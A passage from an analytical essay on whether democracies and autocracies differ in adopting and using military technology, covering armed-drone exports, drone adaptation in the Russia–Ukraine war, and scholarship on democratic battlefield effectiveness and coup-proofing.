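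That is good evidence for the supply explanation. Gulf monarchies mostly went to China for weapons that Western governments would not sell them. If they preferred Chinese weapons because China is also an autocracy, they would presumably buy Chinese tanks and fighters too.

### Was it really the sellers?

If supply explains the gap, non-democracies wanted armed drones no more than democracies did but could get them more easily. Evidence against this would include a rise in demand among non-democracies just as China began selling armed drones, and democracies that could buy them but chose not to.

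There is evidence of both. The Arab uprisings began just before 2011, and wars followed in Libya, Iraq and Yemen. Nigeria was fighting Boko Haram, and Egypt was fighting insurgents in Sinai. Iraq made its first drone strike against the Islamic State in December 2015, and Saudi Arabia had drones on the Yemeni border by October 2016. These governments had urgent new reasons to want armed drones. The finding that non-democracies became over four times as likely to pursue drones could reflect this as well as China's arrival. Pursuit is a poor measure of demand alone, because a government may not start to pursue a weapon until it sees that someone will sell it.

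Price is another complication, because Chinese drones cost a fraction of what Western ones do and non-democracies are poorer on average. China may therefore have helped poor countries in general rather than autocracies in particular. A regression can rule this out only if it lets the effects of both income and regime type change in 2011. Poor democracies that bought Chinese drones would support the price explanation, while rich autocracies that bought them would support the political one. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could afford Reapers but were among China's largest customers, so price can't be the only explanation.

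Several European democracies were slow to arm drones, for reasons that had little to do with supply. The United States approved the sale of armed Reapers to Italy in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition at home kept them from becoming operational until late 2023. Germany agreed to buy armed drones in 2022 after a long public debate about their ethics. The Dutch parliament voted to arm the country's Reapers in April 2022, the cabinet approved this in May 2023, and the defence ministry confirmed in August 2026 that the aircraft were flying with weapons.

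Measured from 2001, the adoption lag is 22 years for Italy and 25 for the Netherlands, compared with 14 for Iraq and the Emirates and at most 14 for Nigeria. Italy and the Netherlands are far richer than Iraq or Nigeria, and they are close allies of the leading manufacturer. Their elected governments were slow because they had to win support at home, as the argument from unchecked power predicts. The two countries also had less need to hurry, since neither was fighting a war on its own territory and both could fly Reapers for surveillance in the meantime.

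Supply best explains why non-democracies acquired drones after 2010 and not before. It is a weaker explanation of why so few democracies acquired them, since China was also willing to sell to democracies, and Serbia and Indonesia bought from it. Most rich democracies, however, are American allies that buy little from China and want equipment that works with American systems. The difference between democracies and non-democracies in this period therefore partly reflects alliance membership.

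### Turkey's customers

The United States tried to regain the market in July 2020. After trying for four years to persuade other members of the control regime to exempt drones, without success, it decided on its own to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. The Trump administration soon approved sales to Taiwan and the Emirates, but the Biden administration paused the Emirati sale in 2021, and the Emirates still have no Reapers.

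Horowitz and colleagues expected American sales to erode the non-democracies' advantage, but the change in policy alone did little. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by the United States, China and Turkey to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

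Turkey is a member of the control regime, but its TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms of weapons, far below the Category I threshold. The 1987 rules therefore never prevented members from exporting light armed drones. The United States could have sold one, so its restraint was a political choice as well as a treaty commitment.

*Analysis-Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift* (Sezer and Gumrukcu, 2026) reports that buyers have found Turkish drones cheaper, faster to deliver and more adaptable than the alternatives. Morocco paid $70 million for 13 TB2s, or about $5.4 million each, while a Reaper cost the US Air Force $22.25 million in 2022 without ground equipment, according to Shephard Media's *April Drone Digest*. Chinese and Iranian drones are cheaper still, but analysts told Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, that they are less precise and worse at long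 missions. Turkish companies are also more willing than their competitors to share technical knowledge.

Turkey also sells to governments that the United States would refuse. In December 2021 American officials reportedly raised humanitarian concerns about Turkish drones in Ethiopia's civil war. Turkey replied that it attaches humanitarian provisions to its arms sales, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

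The number of states with armed drones has risen quickly. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, counted almost a dozen. Drone Wars UK counted 26 in *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) and 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and its November 2026 list has 54. These lists leave out small and single-use drones. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the number of countries with armed military drones of any kind at 118.

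Turkey was the first supplier for 24 of the countries that have acquired armed drones since the start of 2021, by Drone Wars UK's count. The list does not give regime types, so the table adds approximate ones. In 21 cases Turkey was clearly the first supplier and the buyer clearly owns the drones. The table sorts these cases by the type of government in power when the drones arrived and compares them with the customers of the United States and China.

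| First supplier | Countries | Democracies | Near the line | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007–2026 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| China, 2011–2019 | 11 | 2 | Not separated | 9 |
| Turkey, 2021–2026 | 21 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The buyers of American armed drones are Britain, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. Of Turkey's customers, only Poland, Romania, Croatia and Kosovo are clear democracies. Albania, Kenya, Malaysia, the Maldives and Niger held competitive elections but score close to the boundary between democracy and autocracy on graded scales.

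V-Dem now counts about as many democracies as autocracies in the world. If all five borderline countries are democracies, autocracies were about 1.3 times as likely as democracies to get their first armed drones from Turkey. If none is, they were just over four times as likely, close to China's ratio of nine to two. Most of the five would probably count as democracies under Boix and colleagues' minimal conditions, so the lower figure is likely to be closer to the truth. This fits the supply explanation, because the gap appears to have narrowed once a seller was willing to deal with both NATO members and juntas. V-Dem classes Turkey itself as an autocracy, so a seller's regime type does not determine its customers'.

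But the gap has not closed. If all 54 owners are sorted in a similar way by their present governments, about 13 are clear democracies, most of them in Europe, and more than 30 are clear autocracies. The rest, such as Indonesia and Ukraine, are hard to classify. More democracies are acquiring armed drones. Canada and Denmark have ordered armed drones or versions that can carry weapons, for delivery from 2028. India expects its first in 2029, after trying for many years to buy them from the United States. It also spent more than a decade developing its own before giving up in January 2024.

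China still exports armed drones, though its exports of large ones have declined since Turkey's rose, according to Drone Wars UK. In Africa, China has supplied 587 drones to 20 countries, Turkey has supplied 291 and the United States 247, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Only 29 of the American drones were supplied since 2020. These figures measure drones supplied, not how many countries acquired them for the first time.

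Some states have changed regime type since they ordered their drones. Tunisia signed its contract in March 2020 as a democracy and received the aircraft after its president had suspended parliament. Niger's elected government received its TB2s in May 2022. Officers overthrew that government in July 2023, and the army they now command killed 17 civilians in a drone strike on a crowded market in January 2026.

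## Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and both countries build them by the million. Large armed drones, by contrast, cost millions of dollars each, and most of their owners bought them abroad. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia, an autocracy, and Ukraine, which has an elected government, have been adapting the same drone technology for use against each other. If one kind of government adapted much faster than the other, the difference should be visible in this war.

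The two governments differ a little less than this suggests. Russia is clearly an autocracy. Ukraine elected its president and parliament in 2019, but its law forbids elections under martial law, so Volodymyr Zelensky has stayed in office after his five-year term ended in May 2024.

### From radio to cable

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive. The pilot steers it into a target using video from its camera. One radio link carries the pilot's commands and another carries the video, and the enemy tries to break them with jammers, which transmit noise on the same frequencies. Crews report what failed, the makers change the radio or the software, and the enemy looks for a way to jam the new version. Completing this cycle quickly gives a side some weeks or months in which its drones reach their targets.

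Jamming is most effective just before impact, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 5 kilometres from a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 100 metres from the truck, the jammer's signal reaches it about (5,000/100)², or 2,500, times as strongly as the pilot's does.

Ukraine was the first to use FPV drones in large numbers, and at the end of 2023 Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones. In June 2024 Archangel, a Russian volunteer group, complained that the Ukrainians had understood the war sooner and had built up production. That year both armies spent heavily on jammers. These often disabled their own side's drones because neighbouring units did not tell each other when they were switching on their jammers.

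Engineers on both sides hoped that software could steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight without a pilot. Some Russian engineers tried something simpler, a spool of optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries the commands and the video. Jammers do not affect this connection. The drone also emits no radio signal that could reveal its position or its operator's, as Noah Sylvia, a British analyst, explained in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). But the spool makes the drone bigger, slower and easier to shoot down, and the fibre left on the ground can lead the enemy back to the crew.

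According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), the first fibre-optic drone to reach the front in large numbers came from a project founded by Aleksey Chadaev, a political scientist who had become a volunteer, rather than from a defence ministry laboratory. Russian military bloggers had been calling for a breakthrough in drones since 2023. They could complain about equipment, but criticism of the war had limits. In January 2024 a Moscow court jailed Igor Girkin, a nationalist commander who had attacked Putin's handling of the war.

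Accounts differ on when Russia began to use fiber-optic drones. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* dates their first use to spring 2024 and adds that Kyiv at first saw no need for such drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) puts their appearance in late summer. Both may be right if the earlier date refers to trials and the later one to wide use.

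Fiber-optic drones came into wide use in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply road, which Russian crews attacked with the drones. According to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026), Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. Russia also used guided bombs and North Korean troops there, so the drones were only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

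Ukraine's drone service unveiled a domestic fibre spool in late February 2025. At about that time, a team in one of the country's better drone regiments received its first fibre-optic drones. In April the team still used them only when it had to, and most of the regiment's spools were 10 kilometres long. Kyrylo Veres, who commands another leading regiment, said in March that about one Ukrainian drone unit in ten was using fibre-optic drones effectively. Sutea dates Ukraine's recovery to mid-2025. By February 2026 Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own, and one unit had a drone with a range of about 40 kilometres.

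Counting from August 2024, Ukraine took six or seven months to get fiber-optic drones to its better units and almost a year to use them widely. Both periods are three to five months longer if counted from that spring. The delay came mainly from deciding that the drones were worth having and then teaching crews to fly them, since Ukraine already made FPV drones in quantity and could order Chinese spools of fiber-optic cable online. This fits Kroenig's description of democracies as slow to agree that they have a problem, although the delay did not help Ukraine avoid a mistake.

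### Volunteers, ministries and Rubikon

Ukraine developed its way of adopting weapons in an emergency. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) describes how the state's fundraising platform United24 and charities such as Come Back Alive raise money for specific needs and meet them within days. Brave1, a government programme, takes commercial technology such as drones, image recognition and jammers from small firms and gets it into combat within weeks. Programmers work close to the units and send them software updates under fire.

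This system produces many ideas but spreads them unevenly. Ukrainian units buy different drones from different makers, and the best units have their own workshops. According to RFE/RL, the activist Maria Berlinska wrote in August 2025 that Rubikon, Russia's leading drone organisation, "is a system", while most of Ukraine's front was still in chaos. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), the British analyst Bob Tollast similarly thought that small, semi-autonomous Ukrainian units had done very well while Russia had no advanced drone operation, but that Kyiv now needed a clear central plan.

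Russia's drone effort also began with volunteers. The defence ministry has since absorbed many of these groups, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*. State-backed factories, such as the one at Alabuga in Tatarstan, mass-produce long-range attack drones. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov set up Rubikon on 2 August 2024 to combine research, buying, training and combat in one organisation. Its detachments get drones straight from the manufacturers and report problems directly to them, which speeds up adaptation. They mostly target Ukrainian drone pilots, supply vehicles and the antennas that keep Ukrainian crews connected.

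Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, according to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Rubikon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 in November. These videos are propaganda, and nobody has verified them all, but Ukrainian soldiers noticed the change. One deputy commander recalled that enemy tactics in his sector changed completely within two or three days of new elite drone units arriving.

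Ordinary Russian units adapt more slowly, and Rubikon partly makes up for this. It has grown by taking drone teams from regular regiments and lowering its entry standards. Ukraine similarly weakened its front-line brigades when it built up the Drone Line, a group of five drone regiments and brigades meant to strike deeper behind the Russian front.

Some Russian ideas came from lower commands. In summer 2025 one Russian army divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors at two depths, with separate drone crews for each. It allotted 560 drones a day to the deeper zone, 111 of them fibre-optic. Within months the whole group of forces around Pokrovsk used a version of this plan, while an army further north tried a different one. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Ukraine usually innovates first and that Russia then copies the idea and often scales it more effectively.

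The table lists five changes with fairly clear dates. The entries on machine vision come from the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

| Change | First | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones in large numbers | Ukraine, by 2023 | Russia, by 2024 | Uncertain |
| Machine vision to guide the final approach | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine, demonstrated March 2024 | 3 to 9 months |
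| Fibre-optic drones at scale | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine, mid-2025 | 10 or 11 months |
| Separate drone service | Ukraine, 2024 | Russia, late 2025 | Over a year |
| Drone Line | Ukraine, end of 2024 | Russia, summer 2025 | Over half a year |

Ukraine was first with three of the five and Russia with two. Some of the comparisons are loose. Russia's Drone Line was a way of organising existing crews and had little in common with Ukraine's besides the name, and Ukraine's demonstration of machine vision does not show when its units began to use it. But each side has usually followed the other within about a year, much less than the five-to-ten-year lags that Hariri and Wingender found among leading countries over two centuries.

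The advantage in drones has also shifted between the two sides. In late 2025 many Ukrainian soldiers and analysts thought that Ukraine had lost its lead, though Russia's elite drone units did not achieve a breakthrough that autumn. By March 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukrainian strikes had probably disrupted preparations for Russia's spring offensive (Euromaidan Press, *ISW*, 2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that Russian use of FPV drones fell 18 percent in February (NV, *Ukraine's drone swarms systematically dismantle Russian frontline logistics*). A study would therefore have favoured Russia if it ended in December 2025, but could have favoured Ukraine if it ended three months later.

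### How many each side makes

Neither country publishes a full count, and officials mix plans with results. These are the most comparable figures.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than 4 million drones of all kinds | About 4 million FPV drones |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million FPV drones (estimate) | 7.3 million FPV drones (plan) |
| Later | 20 million drones a year (target) | 20 million drones in 2027 (plan) |

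In April 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry gave its 2025 production figure and was aiming for more than 7 million drones in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). By July, Zelensky was putting output at 10 million a year and setting a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a narrower estimate for 2026 of 8 to 9 million FPV drones, which leaves out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (РБК-Україна, 2026, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*).

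The Russian figures come from Russia's opponents. Ukraine's General Staff said in April that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). The table's 2025 figure is calculated from these two numbers. In May, Syrskyi gave a more exact figure of 7.3 million, citing military intelligence (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). The figure for 2027 comes from Andrius Kubilius, the European Union's defence commissioner (Билык, *20 миллионов дронов*, 2026).

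Ukraine and its supporters have a reason to make Russian drone output look large when they ask for money, but Russia also reports rapid growth. Deputy Defence Minister Alexei Krivoruchko said in July that deliveries to the troops had more than doubled since 2025, according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), a Ukrainian News report citing Bloomberg, puts output in April 117 percent above a year earlier.

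If these numbers are roughly right, Ukraine made 10 to 23 percent more FPV drones in 2026 than Russia planned to, which does not support the idea that an autocracy is bound to produce more, at least for cheap drones. But Ukraine did not pay for them alone. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the European Union sent it €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October, and that €15.4 billion of EU defence support for 2026 was still unspent. The headline overstates the increase. The ministry said its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, an increase of about 270 percent, and that figure covers one agency's deliveries rather than national production.

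### The Lancet and the value of guidance

Ruzic's main evidence for rapid Russian adaptation is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until its crew finds a target, then dives into it). Each one costs $30,000 to $35,000. He reports about 2,800 documented Lancet strikes and a Russian claim that 77.7 percent of them hit.

Ruzic's source for both numbers is Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery*, which took them from Russian media. He dates them to mid-2024, but the article reports a count published in January 2025. That count comes from LostArmour, a database run by pro-Russian volunteers. According to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025), LostArmour lists 2,806 Lancets, of which 738 destroyed their targets, 1,444 damaged them, and 417 had no confirmed result.

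A New York Times analysis found that 97 percent of LostArmour's published entries were accurate, but the 77.7 percent hit rate for Lancets is probably still too high. LostArmour's volunteers probably rely on video that Russian units choose to release, which is less likely to show Lancets that the Ukrainians jammed or shot down on the way.

The hit rate also includes targets that were only damaged. Only 26 percent of the listed Lancets destroyed their targets, so Russia used about 3.8 for each target destroyed, at a cost of $114,000 to $133,000. That is still cheap if the target is a howitzer worth several million dollars. But Ruzic's example compares a $30,000 munition that destroys one target with a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100, which makes the munition ten times as cost-effective. With the Lancet's recorded results, the munition would be less than three times as cost-effective as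 the Reaper.

Ruzic attributes fast adaptation to constraint. Russia was short of advanced chips and time, so it accepted technical risk, tested weapons in combat and let operators tell the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, what to change. He says the company's engineers respond within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. He grants that scarcity can also make an army worse, and says that pressure to make weapons cheap and deploy them quickly is what helps.

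Ruzic's evidence does not separate the effect of constraint from the effect of war, because the Russian and Ukrainian systems he admires belong to countries that are fighting, while the Western system he criticises belongs mostly to countries that are not. The Lancet also contained smuggled Nvidia modules for targeting, so part of its success came from evading the constraint. Ruzic does not frame his comparison as one between kinds of government. He thinks any military could in theory adopt the Russian approach, but that nobody could reproduce Ukraine's without a comparable war.

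The Lancet was also the first weapon on either side to use machine vision, software that recognises a shape in the camera picture and keeps the drone pointed at it. A pilot still chooses the target, but the software steers for the last stretch, where jamming is strongest. Like the fibre-optic cable, it helps the drone reach its target despite jamming.

According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as ordinary ones. She estimated that about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine had bought, or some 10,000, had AI guidance, but warned that the real number could be much higher. She thought the Ukrainian military wanted such drones to make up at least half of its 2025 purchases. Yaroslav Azhnyuk,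 whose company makes AI guidance for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent. This fourfold increase is at the top of Bondar's range, but Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in reporting a large gain.

If the number of drones stays the same and half of them hit three or four times as often, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That is a large gain, but much less than the twelve-fold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense expected. Most of that increase would have to come from something other than accuracy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that these systems typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves.

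### What else differs between the two countries

Ukraine could cease to exist as an independent state, while Russia's government chose the war and could end it by withdrawing. That danger alone could explain why Ukrainians improvised sooner than Russians in 2022 and 2023. Russia made its own advance, using fibre-optic drones at scale, only when Ukrainian troops were holding Russian land. Hariri and Wingender found that war speeds up adoption under any government, and a war that threatens national survival probably speeds it up more.

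Russia also has several times Ukraine's population and can replace infantry more easily. A country short of soldiers has a strong reason to use machines instead, whatever its form of government. Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said in October 2026 that technology reduces the risks to soldiers. The theory about casualty-averse voters would predict such a statement, but a dictator short of soldiers could say the same.

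Foreign supply also matters. Ukraine has European money, and Russia has easier access to Chinese parts. In late 2025 Bondar said that other buyers of Chinese drone components were waiting behind Russian orders that ran to May 2026. Regime type may partly explain Ukraine's European funding, since an elected government probably finds it easier to win support from the European Union.

The difficulty can be put as an equation:

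*difference in speed = effect of regime + effect of danger + effect of army size + effect of supply*

The war can show how much faster one country adapted than the other, but not how much of that difference was due to regime type. Suppose Ukraine adapted two months faster on average. Democracy might account for all of that, or it might have slowed Ukraine by three months while greater danger sped it up by five. Adoption dates for more drones would measure the difference more precisely, but they would not separate these causes, because they would come from the same two countries.

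Comparing each country with itself over time gives a little more evidence. Russia had the same ruler and system throughout, yet it was behind on FPV drones in 2023, ahead on fibre-optic ones a year later, and under pressure again in early 2026. Regime type therefore cannot explain these swings, which must come from changes such as Russia's new defence minister, increased drone funding and larger drone force.

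Regime type could still affect where new ideas come from. Volunteers began Russia's work on fibre-optic drones, and the state has since absorbed many volunteer groups. According to FPRI, there have been several attempts to shrink or remove Rubikon's research centre, and about 600 of its people left with their commander when he moved to another drone brigade. Ukraine has centralised too, but its small firms still compete to sell to the army. If independent groups matter as much as the fibre-optic case suggests, Russia should start to fall behind on new designs even while it keeps up in numbers.

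## How well armies use what they adopt

France had plenty of tanks in 1940 and the US Army had working radar on Oahu in 1941, but neither got the result it wanted from them. Political scientists have studied how well armies use their technology mostly by asking whether democracies win more wars and battles than autocracies. In the raw record they do, but scholars dispute whether elections and free speech are the reason, or whether democracies win because they tend to be rich, well educated and safe from military coups.

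### The case that democracies fight better

*Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam 2002) reports that democracies win about 80 percent of the wars they fight. *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam 1998) sets out two competing explanations. One is that democracies choose their wars more carefully, because leaders who must face voters avoid wars they might lose and get better advice from open debate. The other is that democracies fight more effectively once a war begins.

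Only the second explanation concerns how well an army uses its weapons, because a democracy that attacked only weak neighbours could win every time with badly trained crews. Reiter and Stam therefore also studied individual major battles from 1800 to 1982 in *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness* (1998). They tested whether soldiers fight better for a government they consider legitimate, and whether democratic armies are better organised. Supporters of the second explanation also argue that soldiers from free societies show more initiative, and that enemies surrender more readily to armies that treat prisoners well.

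### Twenty-one fair fights

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that regime type hardly matters to who wins wars. He first reproduced the pattern he was disputing. Of 75 wars since 1815, 51 had a clear winner and a measurable difference in Polity scores, and the more democratic side won 36 of those, or 71 percent.

He then removed wars that could not show whether regime type had decided the outcome. In some, one side had more than twice the other's strength on at least two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population. In others, an autocratic ally supplied most of the winning side's strength, or one side cared far more about the outcome. He excluded the Second World War in Europe for two of these reasons. The Allies made 3.8 times as much iron and steel as the Axis, and about three quarters of German casualties fell on the eastern front, against the Soviet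 Union. Of the 21 wars left, the more democratic side won 12, or 57 percent.

If regime type made no difference, the more democratic side would win at least 12 of Desch's 21 wars about one time in three. If its true win rate were still 71 percent, it would win 12 or fewer about 13 percent of the time. The sample is therefore too small to confirm a democratic advantage or rule one out.

Desch's choice of which wars to count is also open to dispute. He excluded lopsided wars unless someone could prove that regime type had caused the imbalance. If democracy makes countries rich, this rule leaves out one of the main ways it helps them win. Desch replies that the evidence for wealth leading to democracy is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

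In his better argument, Desch compares each country with itself over time. Britain has won 35 of the 43 wars it has fought since 1648, most of them long before it was a democracy, while France won 18 of 31. Desch credits Britain's record to wealth, allies and the sea. Israel has been a democracy throughout its history, but it did well in the conventional wars of 1948 and 1967 and badly in Lebanon in 1982.

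Desch also tried to show that democracy has a tiny effect even in Reiter and Stam's own model. By his calculation, one more point on the Polity scale raises an attacker's chance of winning by about 2.7 percentage points, while the figure for military strength is 55 times as large. This comparison is misleading because the two variables are measured on different scales. Polity runs over 20 points, while strength is a share from 0 to 1. If the model is right, ten extra Polity points would add roughly 27 percentage points, a large effect, about the same as raising a side's share of total strength from 40 to 60 percent.

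*How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, a later article in the same journal as Desch's, finds statistical and historical evidence against the claim that democracies pick their wars better. Desch objects that a defeated democratic leader usually loses office, while a defeated dictator may lose his life, so both have good reason to be careful.

### Who loses more soldiers

Battles are more numerous than wars, and their outcomes depend more directly on how soldiers use their equipment. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Biddle and Long used a US Army database of 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had complete information. They measured success by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. A lower ratio means a better attacking army.

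They measured democracy as the attacker's share of the two sides' combined democracy scores, from 0 (only the defender is democratic) to 1 (only the attacker is). All their regressions controlled for numbers of troops, tanks, guns and aircraft sorties. They then added average years of schooling, which side had suffered more coups in the five years before the war, and culture, using each country's main religion as a rough proxy. A negative coefficient means democracy helped the attacker.

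| Added to troops and weapons | Coefficient for democracy | Standard error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.224 | 0.101 | 4 percent |
| Schooling and coups | −0.107 | 0.123 | 8 percent |
| Schooling, coups and culture | +0.362 | 0.140 | 42 percent |

If the logarithms are natural, going from 0 to 1 on the democracy measure cuts the attacker's relative losses by about 20 percent in the first row and raises them by about 44 percent in the last. In the last regression, better schooling reduced an attacker's losses and a recent history of coups increased them.

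If democracy leads to better schools and fewer coups, it helps armies through both, and the first row gives its total effect. If schools and stable government come first and make democracy possible, the last row is a serious challenge to Reiter and Stam. Biddle and Long cannot tell from their data which is true, and they do not conclude that democracy is bad for armies.

The change of sign depends on the culture variables, which are based on few countries. The two that matter most compare the United States with Japan and North Korea, and Israel with its Arab opponents. Once the regression controls for those battles, much of the remaining evidence probably comes from battles between Western armies, many of them against Germany. The positive coefficient may be due in large part to the German army's skill. Biddle and Long warn that something other than culture could distinguish these few states.

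The battle database also has a poor reputation. When Army historians checked 159 entries in 1984, they judged 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army revised the data twice, but Biddle and Long still found that 6 of the 33 entries they checked were off by a fifth or more. They argue that random errors hide real effects rather than create false ones. That holds for errors in the casualty figures, but random errors in the control variables can bias the other estimates in either direction.

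Michael Beckley argued in a 2010 article that economic development explains most of these traits. In his analysis, states with higher incomes per head consistently outfought poorer ones, and the apparent benefits of democracy, Western culture and schooling faded once he controlled for income. Rich countries, whatever their form of government, can afford to train crews properly and keep complicated equipment working. Steven Rosen found in an older study that the wealthier side won almost 80 percent of wars between states, about the same as Reiter and Stam's figure for democracies.

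### Better arms and victory

Hariri and Wingender used their adoption dates to test whether the side with newer weapons wins. For 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, they recorded whether the state that started the war won, counting a draw as half a win. They also counted how many of the weapon types in their data each side had adopted by the year before the war.

Initiators won 70 percent of these wars. Those with more advanced arms than their target won 89 percent, and those with less advanced arms won 50 percent. When Hariri and Wingender added material capabilities and regime type, they got

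*chance that the initiator wins = 0.46 + 0.22 × better arms + 0.24 × greater capabilities + 0.13 × democracy attacking autocracy*

The first two variables are 1 if the initiator has the advantage and 0 if the target does. The last is 1 when a democracy attacks an autocracy, −1 when an autocracy attacks a democracy and 0 when the two have the same kind of regime. Better arms add 22 percentage points, and being a democracy attacking an autocracy adds 13, or 12 if material capabilities are left out of the equation.

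Both estimates for democracy have a standard error of 7 points, which makes their statistical significance borderline. The 95 percent interval for the larger one runs from about −1 to 27 points. Democracy's effect is larger and clearly significant when the regression leaves out arms, so Hariri and Wingender think democracies win partly because they have better weapons. But wealth and a few other traits account for most of democracies' lead in adoption, so some of their apparent advantage in war may come from being rich.

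Hariri and Wingender could check this only partly, because income figures exist for both sides in just 67 of the 103 wars. In those wars, they found that better arms still mattered. They found no effect of income but warn that the sample may be too small to detect one.

The equation is only approximate, since it gives a democracy with better arms and greater capabilities a 105 percent chance of winning when it attacks an autocracy. Hariri and Wingender also don't claim that better arms cause victory. Governments start wars when they expect to win, and a government that has just rearmed may be better prepared in other ways. Another result suggests that the speed of adoption matters during a war as well as before it. Initiators that adopted more new weapon types than their opponents during the war were 26 points more likely to win, again with a wide margin of error. Still, arms explain only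 part of who wins, since half of the initiators with inferior weapons won.

### How rulers weaken their own armies

Coup-proofing means measures rulers take to make it harder for their own army to remove them. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, groups these measures into promotions, command, training and information. Coup-proofing does the most damage to an army that has to combine complex weapons. Tanks, for example, need infantry to deal with hidden anti-tank teams, artillery to suppress the defenders, engineers to get them across rivers and aircraft to watch for enemy reserves.

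The ruler first promotes officers for loyalty. A general whose troops admire him is dangerous to the ruler, who may therefore pass over or dismiss the ablest commanders. The ruler may also transfer officers often so that none builds a following. Tank units then have commanders who don't understand what their vehicles can do and barely know their crews.

A ruler who fears a coup also divides command among rival forces that watch each other and report separately to him, so that no general controls enough troops to seize the capital. But an attack that combines tanks, guns and aircraft needs one officer in charge of them all. Without one, the tanks go in without artillery support because the artillery answers to someone else. Keeping decisions in the palace adds delay, because a commander who sees a gap in the enemy's line has to ask permission to use it.

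A ruler who fears a coup has reason to ban or limit large exercises, because they put armed units with live ammunition on the roads. Where exercises are limited, vehicle crews can drive in a parade but have seldom fired on the move or worked with infantry. Crews lose more practice when their weapons are more complicated.

Finally, the ruler restricts information. Keeping officers from talking freely to neighbouring units makes it hard for them to plot, but also to coordinate an attack. Officers who fear punishment report success even when they fail, so nobody fixes faulty ammunition or bad tactics. The managers of Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme also hid their failures from him.

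These measures help prevent coups by weakening much the same abilities that an army needs for a modern attack. They should do the least harm when an army has simple weapons and a simple task, such as firing rifles from a trench. An autocrat can therefore buy advanced equipment as early as anyone and still lose most of its military value.

### Iraq before and after 1986

Saddam had good reason to fear his officers. The Iraqi army carried out seven coups between 1936 and 1941, and his own party took power in 1968 with the help of officers it removed two weeks later. He had failed the military academy's entrance exam, and he obtained the honorary rank of general in 1976. He filled senior posts with relatives and men from his home region. By 1980 his party militia, the Popular Army, had 250,000 members, compared with 200,000 in the regular army.

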